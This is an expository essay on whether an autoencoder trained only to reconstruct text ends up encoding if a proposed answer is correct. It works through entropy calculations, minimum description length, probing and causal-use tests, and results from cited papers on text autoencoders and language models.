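# Why a reconstruction objective might or might not encode whether an answer is correct

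## What it means for a code to contain the correctness of an answer

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version of it. An encoder turns the input into a code, usually a vector of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The training data needs no labels because each input is also the target output. Engineers use the codes for compression, search and spotting unusual items, and researchers study them to find out what a network learns from unlabeled data.

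Suppose that every input is a short text containing a problem and a proposed answer. Some answers are right and some are wrong, and training pushes the network to reconstruct all of them, mistakes included. The network never receives correctness labels, but representing whether an answer is right may still help it compress the text into the code or reconstruct the text from it. People disagree about whether it does, partly because they use "encode" to mean at least three different things.

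### One sum through an autoencoder

Take the text "37 + 45 = 82" and assume that the network reads it as five tokens (the units, often whole words or numbers, into which language models cut text): "37", "+", "45", "=" and "82". The encoder receives all five and computes a code z from them. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, describe a working system with this layout, built at Meta for 200 languages. Its encoder is a transformer, the network design behind current language models, and produces one vector per token; SONAR then averages these vectors into one. The decoder gets that single vector and writes the text back one token at a time, with access to what it has already written. Engineers call a decoder of this sort autoregressive. (SONAR's training mixes in other goals, chiefly translation, so it is an example of the architecture more than of a pure reconstruction objective.)

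At each position the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the actual input and adjusts both halves of the network to lower the cross-entropy loss:

L(x) = − Σᵢ log₂ q(xᵢ | z)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token of the input x, and q(xᵢ | z) is the probability that the decoder gives to that token. With an autoregressive decoder, q also depends on the tokens before position i. If the decoder puts all its probability on "82" in the last position, that position adds nothing to the loss. At a probability of one half it adds 1 bit, and at one in a hundred it adds 6.6 bits. So the loss is a graded count of wrongly rebuilt tokens, in which an error adds more the less probability the decoder gave to the original token. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies this kind of loss, summed over all positions, to an autoencoder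 that packs four tokens into ten numbers and rebuilds over 99.9 percent of tokens correctly.

The reconstruction loss has no term for correctness. If the input is "37 + 45 = 83", the target for the last position is "83", and a decoder that corrects it to "82" incurs a higher loss. Replacing the cross-entropy with another reconstruction loss would not change this, because any such loss depends only on the input and its rebuilt copy. In a textbook on generative models, Lu (2026) writes the general training problem as minimising G(x, D(E(x))), where E is the encoder, D is the decoder and G is any measure of the discrepancy between the input and the copy.

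Correctness can therefore affect training only indirectly, by making the copy better. Lu argues that the reconstruction loss works as a "forcing function" that makes the encoder keep every feature the decoder needs, which for text includes syntax, meaning and even style. The argument is sound, but it covers only what the decoder needs, and it is not obvious that reproducing a sum requires information about whether the sum is correct.

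The later arguments also rely on a standard result about the loss. *Discrete Flow Maps* (2026) explains that expected cross-entropy is lowest when a predictor's outputs equal the true conditional probabilities of the tokens. A decoder therefore does best when it gives "82" the probability that "82" has in the data, given all the information available to the decoder. Because the loss rewards matching these frequencies, it favors correct answers to the extent that they are the frequent ones.

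### Correctness belongs to the pair

The same two characters, "82", are a correct answer to "37 + 45" and a wrong answer to "37 + 46". Correctness is therefore a relation between a problem p and an answer a, which can be written as a function c(p, a) that equals 1 if a solves p and 0 if it does not.

An encoder that receives only an answer, such as "82", therefore cannot compute c, however large it is, because the same input would have to yield 1 for one question and 0 for another. At best it could learn a base rate, for instance that answers with eleven decimal places tend to be wrong in a given collection. Spelling mistakes are different because they usually show in the word itself.

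An encoder that receives the whole text can, in principle, check many kinds of answers. There are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, so a table of the right sums would be enough to check any of them. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Confirming that 3,233 factors into 53 and 61 takes one multiplication, while finding the factors takes a search. But for a long proof or a hard piece of code, a given encoder may not be able to carry out the check in its fixed number of layers.

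A code can therefore store the problem in one part and the answer in another without any single part showing whether they match. For the code to also contain a correctness flag, meaning a part whose value is c(p, a), the encoder would have to check the answer against the problem and store the result.

### Recoverable, readable, used

The claim that a code encodes correctness can mean that correctness is recoverable, so that some procedure, however complicated, computes c(p, a) from the code. It can also mean that correctness is readable, so that a simple classifier, usually a linear one, can extract it. Researchers call such a classifier a probe and train it on codes with known labels. Or it can mean that the decoder uses correctness, so that its output would change if only that part of the code changed.

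If a probe fails to read a property from a code, the code may still contain it. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, trained probes on sentence codes for ten simple properties, including which of 1,000 listed words a sentence contains. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the words of its input, yet the probe picked the right word from autoencoder codes only about 17 to 23 percent of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the codes might store the words "in a complex way" that the probe can't read, but codes that had lost the words would produce the same score.

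### Why a lossless code settles recoverability

Entropy and mutual information measure how much a code holds. The entropy of a variable, H(X) = − Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits needed to state its value. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits needed to state Y to someone who already knows X. It is zero if X is the top face of a coin and Y is the underside. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the difference H(Y) − H(Y | X), the number of bits that X provides about Y.

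If half the answers in a collection are right, the correctness C of an answer has entropy H(C) = 1 bit. Anyone who has the full text can do the sum and determine C without further information, so the text supplies the whole bit.

Suppose next that the code is lossless, meaning that different texts always get different codes. Then one can turn the code back into the text, read off the problem and the answer, do the sum and compare. Correctness is recoverable, and the argument has used nothing about training. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove the same thing for grammatical properties and the language model BERT. With correctness in place of grammar, and E⁻¹ for the function that turns codes back into texts, their proof is one line:

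I(C; X) ≥ I(C; E(X)) ≥ I(C; E⁻¹(E(X))) = I(C; X)

Both inequalities hold because applying a function to data can never add mutual information (the data-processing inequality). The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so the code in the middle contains exactly as much information about C as the text does. Pimentel and colleagues understandably call the result cynical, because it makes searching for grammar in such codes pointless if the aim is only to establish that the grammar is there.

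Pimentel and colleagues assume that codes are lossless because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many real vectors, and they set aside the limited precision of computer numbers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that transformer language models map different texts to different internal states, report no collisions in billions of tests on six models, and give an algorithm that rebuilds the exact input. Their result concerns the full sequence of internal vectors, one for each token, but an autoencoder with a bottleneck, which limits how much information the code can carry, passes on much less. *Know Your Limits* (2025) measures the size of such a code as the number of entries times the bits per entry. A code of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ texts, so it must lose information if there are more texts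 than that.

A detail lost in reconstruction may be small and still matter. Duquenne and colleagues give an example in which SONAR rebuilt a sentence with "warned" in place of "cautioned" and "early stages" in place of "early days", changes a reader would hardly notice. An equally small change in a sum can turn "82" into "83" and make a right answer wrong.

A correctly rebuilt answer does not prove that the code contained it. A decoder that can add will write "82" after "37 + 45 =" without using the code at that position, and Duquenne and colleagues warn that their decoder may restore information from its own language modelling. Wrong answers are a better test. If the decoder rebuilds both "37 + 45 = 82" and "37 + 45 = 83" correctly, the two texts must have different codes, because a decoder that picks its most probable tokens produces the same output from the same code.

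Still, wherever reconstruction is close to perfect on right and wrong answers alike, correctness can be recovered from the code. This holds even for absurd codes. Lu describes an encoder of unlimited power that numbers the training examples from 1 to N, paired with a decoder that looks the number up. The code is a single number, but it is lossless, so correctness can be recovered by looking up the example. If the numbering is arbitrary, a simple classifier has no pattern to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. When no two texts share their internal states, recovery has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. A dispute about whether the reconstruction objective favours correctness therefore has to concern what a probe can read or what the decoder uses, rather than recoverability.

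### Usable information

Readability needs a separate measure because mutual information doesn't measure how hard that information is to extract, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the strongest probe available, since a probe's loss can only understate the information in a code, and a better probe understates it less. In theory, BERT's codes can never hold less information about parts of speech than a plain table of word vectors, but even with strong probes they appeared to hold more in only five of the eleven languages tested. The paper concludes that the field should define "ease of extraction" and names one possible attempt.

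That attempt is Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The idea is to fix in advance which predictors the reader of the code may employ. Call this set V, the predictive family; it might contain all logistic regressions, or all networks of a certain size. Each predictor f in V takes the code Z and outputs a probability for each value of C. The definitions then copy Shannon's, with the restriction added:

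H_V(C | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(C | Z) that any f in V can reach

H_V(C) = the lowest average that any f in V can reach without the code

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

For readers limited to V, the last line is the usable information that the code holds about correctness. Xu and colleagues also require V to include the option of ignoring the input, so the quantity is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, the definitions reduce to ordinary entropy, conditional entropy and mutual information.

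A small calculation shows how far the two measures can diverge. Let the code consist of three numbers, the two summands and the answer, such as (37, 45, 82). Half the answers are right, and the wrong ones miss by the same amounts upwards as downwards, equally often, whatever the summands. The code is lossless, so it holds the full bit about correctness. Let V be the logistic regressions, the usual linear probes. A logistic regression forms a weighted sum of the three numbers and converts a higher sum into a higher probability of "right". What it would need to detect is the gap between the given answer and the true sum, and right answers sit in the middle of that scale, at zero, with errors on both sides. Any weighting that lowers the probability for answers that are too high raises it for answers that are too low, and on balance the loss goes up. The best available prediction is a flat 50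 percent, and the usable information is exactly zero. (A hard cut placed by hand could sort three answers in four, at the price of misjudging every error on one side.)

If a fourth number, the square of the gap, is added to the code, a logistic regression can separate right answers from wrong ones arbitrarily well. The usable information rises from zero to nearly the full bit, while the mutual information stays the same because the fourth number can be calculated from the other three. Xu and colleagues emphasize that, under their definition, computation can create usable information, which violates the data-processing inequality. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher, which contains all the information about the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense but almost none that a reader who cannot break the cipher can use. Decrypting the message makes that information usable without adding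 to it.

A correctness flag would be a fourth number of this kind. So whether correctness is readable depends on whether training leads the encoder to make the comparison and store the result, or something close to it, in a form a simple classifier can detect.

### What the decoder uses

A probe shows what a simple classifier could do with the code, whereas the loss depends on the code only through what the decoder does with it. A correctness flag that the decoder ignored would not lower the loss, and in a code with little spare capacity it would take up room that other content could fill. Of the three claims, the one about use therefore bears most directly on what the training objective rewards.

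Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) formally defines a model as not using a property M if forcing M to different values leaves the distribution of its outputs unchanged, and proves that a readout may still decode M perfectly from such a model. (The paper's term "encoding" is weaker than "recoverable" here, since it requires only that mutual information be above zero.) For the sum, the experiment would alter only the part of the code of "37 + 45 = 82" that carries correctness and check whether the decoder's probability for "82" changes.

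Such experiments have found mismatches in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens no longer affected the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens flipped predictions, even though probes recovered little about the count. For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work that removed the information a probe had identified and measured how much task performance fell. That work found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on that information.

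*The Objective Decides* (2026) comes closest to the present question because it varies the training objective. It studies networks that learn to predict physical systems in which some quantity, such as energy, stays constant. A probe could read this quantity almost perfectly from a network that did not use it. When the objective rewarded conserving the quantity, the same direction in the network's internal space began to drive its predictions. These networks are physics models, not text autoencoders, so the result does not automatically apply here. But it suggests that being able to read correctness from a code is, on its own, weak evidence that reconstruction rewards correctness, and that we should also examine what the loss rewards.

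### Three views

There are three competing views of what an autoencoder's loss rewards when the text is a problem with an answer. The first is that it rewards representing how the two are related, because a right answer needs few or no bits of its own once the problem is in the code. The second is that storing the problem and the answer separately is enough, because the decoder can rebuild both from such a code, so the loss doesn't reward comparing them. The third is that the encoder does relate the answer to the problem, but represents only how predictable the answer is. Predictability coincides with correctness in data where the expected answer is right, but not where people repeatedly make the same mistake.

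## The case that reconstruction rewards representing the relation

Storing a problem and its answer separately wastes space when the problem largely determines the answer. Someone who can add and has written down "37 + 45" doesn't need to write down "82" as well, and needs more space only when the given answer is something else. An autoencoder's bottleneck limits how much its code can store. If the code uses the relation between problem and answer, it has more room for the rest of the text, and the reconstruction improves. The reconstruction objective would then reward the network for representing the relation.

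For a simple collection of texts, one can calculate the size of this reward exactly.

### Addition modulo 100

Suppose every problem is X + Y modulo 100, where X and Y are whole numbers from 0 to 99 and all pairs are equally frequent. "Modulo 100" means keeping only the last two digits of the sum, so 67 + 45 gives 12. Suppose also that 95 percent of the answers are right and the rest are random errors, spread evenly over the 99 wrong values.

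There are 10,000 problems, so identifying the one in a text takes log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits. Each of the 100 possible answers occurs equally often over the whole collection, so an answer stored alone takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. A code that stores the problem and answer separately needs 19.93 bits per text.

A decoder that has the problem and can add needs much less. It needs a correctness flag, which has an entropy of

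H(C) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.29 bits

If the answer is wrong, the decoder also needs information about which of the 99 wrong values to write. That takes log₂ 99 = 6.63 bits, but only in one text out of twenty, so the average is 0.33 bits. Adding the 0.29 bits needed to specify whether the answer is correct gives a conditional entropy of 0.62 bits for the answer given the problem. This is 6.03 bits per text less than the entropy of the answer alone, a reduction of about nine tenths.

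The saving shrinks as errors become more common. If half the answers are wrong, the flag takes a full bit and naming the error takes 3.31 bits on average. Encoding the answer given the problem therefore takes 4.31 bits, a saving of 2.33 bits.

| Average bits per text | 5% of answers wrong | 50% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 13.29 | 13.29 |
| Answer stored alone | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Correctness flag | 0.29 | 1.00 |
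| Naming the error | 0.33 | 3.31 |
| Answer given the problem | 0.62 | 4.31 |
| Saving | 6.03 | 2.33 |

(Because of rounding, some differences are off by 0.01.)

### What the short code looks like

The short code consists of the problem, the flag and, if the flag is "wrong", a description of the error. The code for "37 + 45 = 82" is (37, 45, right). The code for "37 + 45 = 83" is (37, 45, wrong, 1), where 1 is the given answer minus the true sum, modulo 100.

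In this code, a right answer adds −log₂ 0.95 = 0.07 bits to the encoding of the problem. A wrong answer adds 10.95 bits: 4.32 for the rare value of the flag and 6.63 for the error. Encoded separately from the problem, either answer would take 6.64 bits. The code is still shorter on average, because it saves 6.57 bits on each of nineteen texts for every one on which it uses 4.31 extra bits.

The saving remains when each part of the code uses a whole number of bits. Fourteen bits are enough to number the problems, one bit holds the flag, and seven more identify the error in the 5% of texts that have one. The average is 14 + 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 15.35 bits, against 14 + 7 = 21 bits for storing the problem and answer separately. The flag takes a full bit because reducing it to 0.29 bits would require packing the flags of many texts together, and an autoencoder computes a separate code for each text.

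### Why the saving equals the mutual information

Write P for the problem and A for the answer. Stored separately, they take H(P) + H(A) bits. A lossless code for the pair can't average fewer bits than the joint entropy H(P, A), which equals H(P) + H(A | P): first state the problem, then whatever about the answer is still open. The most that a code can save is the difference:

H(P) + H(A) − [H(P) + H(A | P)] = H(A) − H(A | P) = I(P; A)

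The right-hand side is the mutual information between the problem and the answer, so the incentive to exploit their relation equals the number of bits the problem provides about the answer.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the code could just as well leave out part of the problem instead of the answer. A decoder that can subtract recovers X = 37 from (45, 82, right), where 45 is Y and 82 is the answer. This code is as short as the one that leaves out the answer, so the incentive favors using the relation but doesn't determine which numbers the code keeps.

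The saving also can't exceed the entropy of the answer. If the question were only whether X + Y is even, the "yes" or "no" would take 1 bit alone and, with 5 percent errors, 0.29 bits given the problem. There is only one wrong answer, so the problem and the flag together determine the answer, but the saving is only 0.71 bits. A network can save more on long answers that follow from the problem, such as worked derivations, if it can work them out. Mutual information includes anything the problem predicts about the answer, so systematic errors add to it just as right answers do.

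### Minimum description length

The reasoning is a case of a general theory of learning, minimum description length (MDL), which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarizes it as the claim that the shortest description of a set of data provides the best explanation of it. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data allows a shorter description. In its earliest version, the principle picks the hypothesis H that minimizes

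L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help.

Grünwald gives an example with the same structure as the sums. A table lists the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. To compress the table, one describes the coefficients of Newton's law, then the heights, and then only the differences between the measured and predicted times. When a hypothesis fits well, Grünwald writes, "we only have to code the errors". The heights correspond to the problems, the times to the answers, and the differences to the error descriptions.

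Random errors have no such shortcut. Grünwald proves that a code fixed in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of shortening a series of coin tosses by more than 20 bits. For the same reason, no code can identify a random error in the sums using fewer than 6.63 bits on average.

MDL applies directly to a decoder's training loss. Grünwald shows that, apart from rounding, every probability distribution P corresponds to a code whose word for x has length −log₂ P(x), and that every such code corresponds to a distribution. The cross-entropy loss is a sum of terms of this form. If a decoder's loss on a text is 0.62 bits, someone with the same decoder and the same code would still need a message of 0.62 bits, ignoring rounding, to restore the text exactly.

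In *Autoencoders, Minimum Description Length and Helmholtz Free Energy*, Hinton and Zemel use the minimum description length principle to derive a training objective for autoencoders. They imagine a sender transmitting a set of inputs to a receiver without loss. The sender needs bits for each input's code, for the differences between the input and the decoder's copy, and, once, for the decoder's weights. Hinton and Zemel leave out the bits for the weights on the grounds that they become negligible once there is enough data.

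For the sums, the decoder has to contain the rule for adding. The clumsiest way to supply it is a table of all 10,000 results, which takes about 66,400 bits. At 6.03 bits saved per text, the total saving exceeds the size of the table after about 11,000 texts. With half the answers wrong, it takes about 28,500. A general procedure for addition is far shorter than the table, so it would take fewer texts. The plain reconstruction loss doesn't penalize the use of weights, although a network has a limited number of them.

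Hinton and Zemel also tested their training goal on 200 images of curves. Each image had 8 by 12 pixels, but five random heights determined all of the pixels. The network had four groups of six units and coded an image with one unit from each group. After training, each group represented the height of one segment of the curve. New images took about 7 bits for the code and 18 for the reconstruction, compared with 4 and 36 for a network with a single group of 24 units, which could use only one unit at a time. So the network with four groups learned, without labels, to represent something close to the quantities that had generated the images, and this saved 15 bits per image.

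This supports the idea that compression leads an autoencoder to use how the parts of its input depend on each other. It doesn't show an autoencoder learning a correctness flag. Every image followed the rule for drawing curves, so there were no exceptions for a flag to record, and the decoder's weights encoded the rule.

### What the encoder and the decoder must compute

The mutual information is an upper limit on the saving, and a network can achieve that saving only if it can do the arithmetic. To use the flag code, the encoder must check the given answer against X + Y, set the flag and, if the answer is wrong, compute its distance from the true sum. The decoder must compute the sum from X and Y, then output it unchanged if the answer was correct or shift it by that distance if it was wrong.

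If the decoder can't add, it can't get "82" from (37, 45, right), so the code has to contain "82" itself. If the encoder can't check answers, it can't set the flag, and the decoder can't tell from the code when to output something other than the sum. A network that can't add therefore gains nothing from the 6.03 bits. The incentive for an actual network is closer to usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined for a limited set of predictors, than to mutual information.

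Because mutual information is symmetric, a network can sometimes use the relation between a problem and its answer to shorten its code without being able to solve the problem. If the problem is to factor 3,233, the code can keep the factors 53 and 61 and leave out 3,233, so that the decoder has to multiply rather than search.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, stated the compression argument in terms of minimum description length and tested how well networks learn such relations from text that contains mistakes. The test used language models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. These models predict the next piece of text and have no bottleneck, so the results are evidence about what networks learn to predict, but not about the codes a bottleneck produces.

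Model size mattered a great deal. Krestnikov trained some models on a corpus with no false rule and measured how much probability they gave to the correct string among 18 candidates. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 99.7 percent, and one with 3.5 million gave it 64.1 percent. The small model had only partly learned the relation, so a decoder like it would get only part of the saving. In a harder test, models with up to 86 million parameters learned from corpora that included wrong solutions, and none ever generated a correct answer to a multi-step arithmetic problem.

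In the main experiment, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a random error. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give half the probability to the correct solution and half to all the possible errors together. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution received 59.0 percent, while smaller models did not favor it. The compression argument holds without the extra 9 percentage points. In the modulo-100 collection with half the answers wrong, a decoder that matches the frequencies exactly saves the 2.33 bits, because it puts half its probability on a single value and spreads the other half over 99.

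Krestnikov also tried to show that description length drives the preference. The models learned from a corpus in which a false multiplication rule added an offset from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. A longer table makes the false rule longer to describe, so the share of the correct answer should have grown. At 86 million parameters, it was 55.6, 51.9, 52.6 and 51.3 percent. Krestnikov concludes that compression "remains motivation, not a measured mechanism". This weakens the case for a relational code less than it may seem to, because the result concerns L(H), the length of the rule's description, which counts only once, whereas the 6.03 bits belong to L(D | H) and recur with every text. The test was also imperfect, since the models learned the longer tables less well. Still, the existence of a shortest description does not mean that training finds it.

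### The Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis

In August 2025 Nellessen published *Investigating Internal Representations of Correctness in SONAR Text Autoencoders*, a write-up of a short project that trained probes on the codes of Meta's SONAR. Nellessen started from the idea that information about correctness should help the decoder, because something is easier to rebuild from a compressed version if one knows that it follows certain rules. The probes gave their clearest signal when comparing short Python functions that ran with ones that failed, for example by dividing by zero. Nellessen drew the Decoder Efficiency Hypothesis from this comparison.

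Nellessen proposes that valid programs may be "fundamentally easier to reconstruct" than broken ones. He argues that valid structures are more compressible because they follow consistent rules, so the model probably develops shortcuts for common valid patterns. He extends this explanation to natural language and concludes that correctness is a natural by-product of the autoencoding objective.

The hypothesis combines two claims, that valid text is cheaper to encode and that the code therefore marks whether a text is valid.

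The modulo-100 collection supports the claim about encoding length. With 5 percent errors, encoding a right answer takes 0.07 bits given the problem, and encoding a wrong one takes 10.95. Even with half the answers wrong, a right answer takes 1 bit and any particular wrong one takes 7.63. This second gap arises entirely because the errors are spread over many different answers, since right and wrong answers are equally frequent overall. Krestnikov warns about the same effect in language models. If errors can take many forms, a model that only reproduces frequencies will assign the right answer a higher probability than any single wrong one. In the main experiment, the 86-million-parameter model ranked the correct solution above the error from its corpus in 87.4 percent of pairs, but gave the correct solution only 59.0 percent of the probability when all possible errors were counted.

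Valid text also doesn't inherently take fewer bits to encode than invalid text. Grünwald notes that a grammar helps to compress English text "as long as it is syntactically mostly correct". A program that divides by zero may differ from a working one in a single character, and it takes more bits to encode only if such programs are rare in the training data. Nellessen also appeals to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given text. For short texts, as Grünwald points out, this length can depend on arbitrary details of the programming language, so it tells us little about functions of a few lines.

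Lower loss on correct answers doesn't imply that the code marks whether an answer is correct. Suppose an encoder stores the problem and drops the answer, so "37 + 45 = 82" and "37 + 45 = 83" get the same code. A decoder that can add gives "82" a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the wrong values, so its loss is 0.07 bits on the first text and 10.95 on the second. The correct answer keeps its full 10.88-bit advantage, although the code contains nothing about correctness. In Hinton and Zemel's terms, the sender has moved the 0.62 bits from the code cost to the reconstruction cost, and the total is still 13.91 bits.

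MDL leaves this gap in the inference by design. Grünwald stresses that the theory deals only with the lengths of encodings, not the encodings themselves, and many codes have the same lengths. One could give each of the 10,000 right texts an arbitrary 14-bit codeword and each of the 990,000 wrong texts an arbitrary 22-bit codeword. The average would be 14.4 bits, less than for the whole-bit flag code, though no bit in these codewords serves as a flag. A codeword's length would still reveal whether its text is right, but an autoencoder's vector wouldn't provide that clue because it has the same number of entries for every text.

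Training an autoencoder doesn't restrict the form of the code either. *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a system in which one language model turns another model's internal state into words and a third rebuilds the state from the words. The paper notes that even in this system, the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable or its meaning to relate to the state.

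Nellessen's shortcuts suggest how to supply the missing step in the argument from compression to a mark in the code. A decoder with a shortcut for sums can copy the incorrect "37 + 45 = 83" exactly only if something in the code overrides the shortcut. The argument therefore needs a decoder that predicts the right answer and an encoder that marks the exceptions.

Even if the encoder marks whether the answer is correct, a linear probe may not be able to read the mark. The encoder could replace the flag and the error description with one number, the signed distance from the true sum, which is 0 for a right answer. This takes no more bits and still lets the decoder reconstruct the answer. But if the vector stores the distance along a single line, a linear probe could barely detect correctness from it, because errors lie on both sides of zero. For the probe to succeed, the network would have to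 represent the presence of an error separately from the error itself, for instance because its decoder uses one signal to switch off the shortcut and another to choose the replacement.

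## The case that the separate contents suffice

A decoder that receives both "37 + 45" and "82" can rebuild the text by copying one after the other. It doesn't need to add, and it handles "37 + 45 = 83" the same way. With the flag code, an arithmetic error in either half can put a wrong number into the copy. If the code has room for both the problem and the answer, copying alone can reduce the loss to zero, so comparing the two can't lower it further.

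### Two codes with the same loss

A small example proves the point. Suppose the problem p and the answer a are one bit each, and the answer is correct when it equals the problem. There are then four possible texts, which we assume for now are equally frequent. Code A stores the problem and the answer, (p, a). Code B stores the problem and a bit m, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

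| Problem | Answer | Correct? | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | no | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | no | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Both codes use two bits and give the four texts four different codewords. The decoder for code A copies both bits. The decoder for code B copies p and then writes p again if m is 1, or the opposite bit if m is 0. Both decoders rebuild every text perfectly, so both codes have zero loss.

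A linear probe can read correctness from code B by looking at the second entry. With code A, it has to compute a score w₁p + w₂a + b and classify the text as correct if the score is above zero. The scores of the two correct texts, (0, 0) and (1, 1), add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores of the two incorrect texts, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Classifying all four texts properly would require a positive sum for the correct texts and a sum of zero or less for the incorrect ones, which is impossible because the sums are equal. Geometrically, the four codewords are the corners of a square, with the correct texts on one diagonal and the incorrect texts on the other, so no straight line separates them. For logistic regressions, the best prediction is again 50 percent for every text, and the usable information about correctness is zero.

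Correctness can be recovered from both codes, as it can from any lossless code. The codes differ only in how easily correctness can be read from them, and the loss doesn't depend on that. So there is no reason for training on the loss alone to produce code B rather than code A.

Code B doesn't make more information readable overall, either. In code B, the answer is 1 exactly when the two entries are equal, so a linear probe can't read it. A code with three entries, (p, a, m), would let a linear probe read all three, but the third entry wouldn't improve the reconstruction.

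With only four texts, a network could easily end up with readable correctness by chance. There are 24 ways to assign the texts to the four codewords, and in 16 of these a line can separate the correct texts from the others. Chance becomes a much less likely explanation as the number of texts grows. The modulo-100 collection has a million possible texts, of which 10,000 are right, and codewords of 20 bits are enough to tell them all apart. There are about 2⁸⁰˒⁸⁰⁰ ways to choose which codewords stand for the right texts, and a linear probe could single out fewer than 2⁴⁰⁰ of these sets without error. If correctness is perfectly readable from such a code, the arrangement must be due to something other than chance.

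### Arbitrary codes in text autoencoders

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, prove a general version of the two-code argument. They study adversarial autoencoders, in which an additional network pushes the codes to look like random draws from a fixed distribution. Once the codes look like this, we can treat them as a given set of n points, and all that remains is to match the n training texts to the points. They prove that the lowest loss a decoder can reach is the same for every one-to-one assignment.

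The proof starts with the best decoder for some assignment of texts to points, then shuffles the texts among the points. A new decoder can give each text, at its new point, the probability that the old decoder gave the text previously there. Every term of the old loss reappears in the new one, so the total stays the same. (Shen and colleagues also require the decoder's log-probabilities to change only gradually as the code moves, and shuffling the texts preserves this property.) An encoder could therefore swap the codes of "37 + 45 = 82" and "12 + 30 = 99" without changing the loss, provided that the decoder made the same swap.

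The theorem assumes an encoder that can produce any assignment and a decoder that can match any distribution within the limit on gradual change. Shen and colleagues checked whether a real network behaves similarly. They generated five random sequences of 50 bits and made 100 variants of each by flipping each bit with a probability of 0.2. An adversarial autoencoder with only two numbers in its code rebuilt all 500 variants perfectly, but it mixed the codes of the five families together. Perfect reconstruction didn't require the layout of the codes to reflect even the most obvious structure in the data, the grouping into families.

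Their remedy is denoising, which means corrupting the input and training the network to rebuild the original. This makes the loss depend on the layout of the codes. If random corruption can turn two texts into each other, the corrupted input sometimes doesn't show which one was the original, and Shen and colleagues prove that the loss is then lower when the two have neighboring codes. In the experiment with 50-bit sequences, denoising separated the five families. For sentences from Yelp reviews, the corruption deleted random words. About 1.5 to 2 times as many of the sentences closest in wording to a given sentence then had codes near its own, compared with the plain adversarial autoencoder.

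Denoising even produced a direction for sentiment, which nobody had labeled during training. Shen and colleagues averaged the codes of positive reviews and of negative reviews separately, then used the difference to shift the codes of new sentences. When they multiplied the shift by 1.5, a classifier judged that the sentiment had changed as intended in 73.6 percent of cases, compared with 25.1 percent without denoising.

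That result doesn't carry over easily to correctness. Sentiment usually shows in individual words such as "rude" or "fantastic", whereas "37 + 45 = 82" and "37 + 45 = 83" share every token except the last. Word deletion therefore favors placing a right sum near its wrong variants and far from most other right sums. When the corruption deletes the answer, the decoder has to predict it from the problem, which rewards learning to add. But the encoder then doesn't receive the answer, so it can't encode whether the answer was right.

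In the two-bit example, a preference for neighboring codes favors code A. The texts (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ only in the problem, and their codewords differ in one entry under code A but in both entries under code B.

Training may start with the same bias. The theorem gives the best loss a decoder can reach with each assignment, but it doesn't predict which assignment training will find. In a supplementary test, Shen and colleagues found that an untrained encoder with random weights already kept many similarly worded sentences close together. They suspect that training on reconstruction alone doesn't overturn this initial bias. If so, plain autoencoders don't assign codes at random, but their initial bias is based on wording and doesn't specifically favor correctness.

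### What changes when space has a price

The two codes are no longer equally good if training penalizes code length and errors are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of the answers are wrong and that 0 and 1 remain equally frequent as problems. The answer is then 0 or 1 equally often, so the second entry of code A takes a full bit. The second entry of code B is nearly always 1 and takes only 0.29 bits. Code B therefore takes 1.29 bits per text, while code A takes 2. With 1 percent errors, code B takes 1.08.

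This reply is correct, but it depends on how the size of a code is measured. Both codes are lossless, so they have the same joint entropy, 1.29 bits at an error rate of 5 percent. A compressor that encodes the two entries together can exploit the rarity of (0, 1) and (1, 0) in code A, and over many texts it will store code A as compactly as code B. Code B takes fewer bits only if each entry is encoded separately. The difference between the two measures is the total correlation, the sum of the entries' entropies minus their joint entropy, which is 0.71 bits for code A and zero for code B. A plain autoencoder uses neither measure, because its vector has the same number of entries whatever they contain.

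Some autoencoders do penalize total correlation. Most of them are variational autoencoders, which map each input to a probability distribution over codes and are penalized for the information the distribution carries. Their designers hoped for disentangled codes, in which each entry varies with one independent factor behind the data, such as an object's shape or position. In code B, the problem and the presence of an error would be two such factors.

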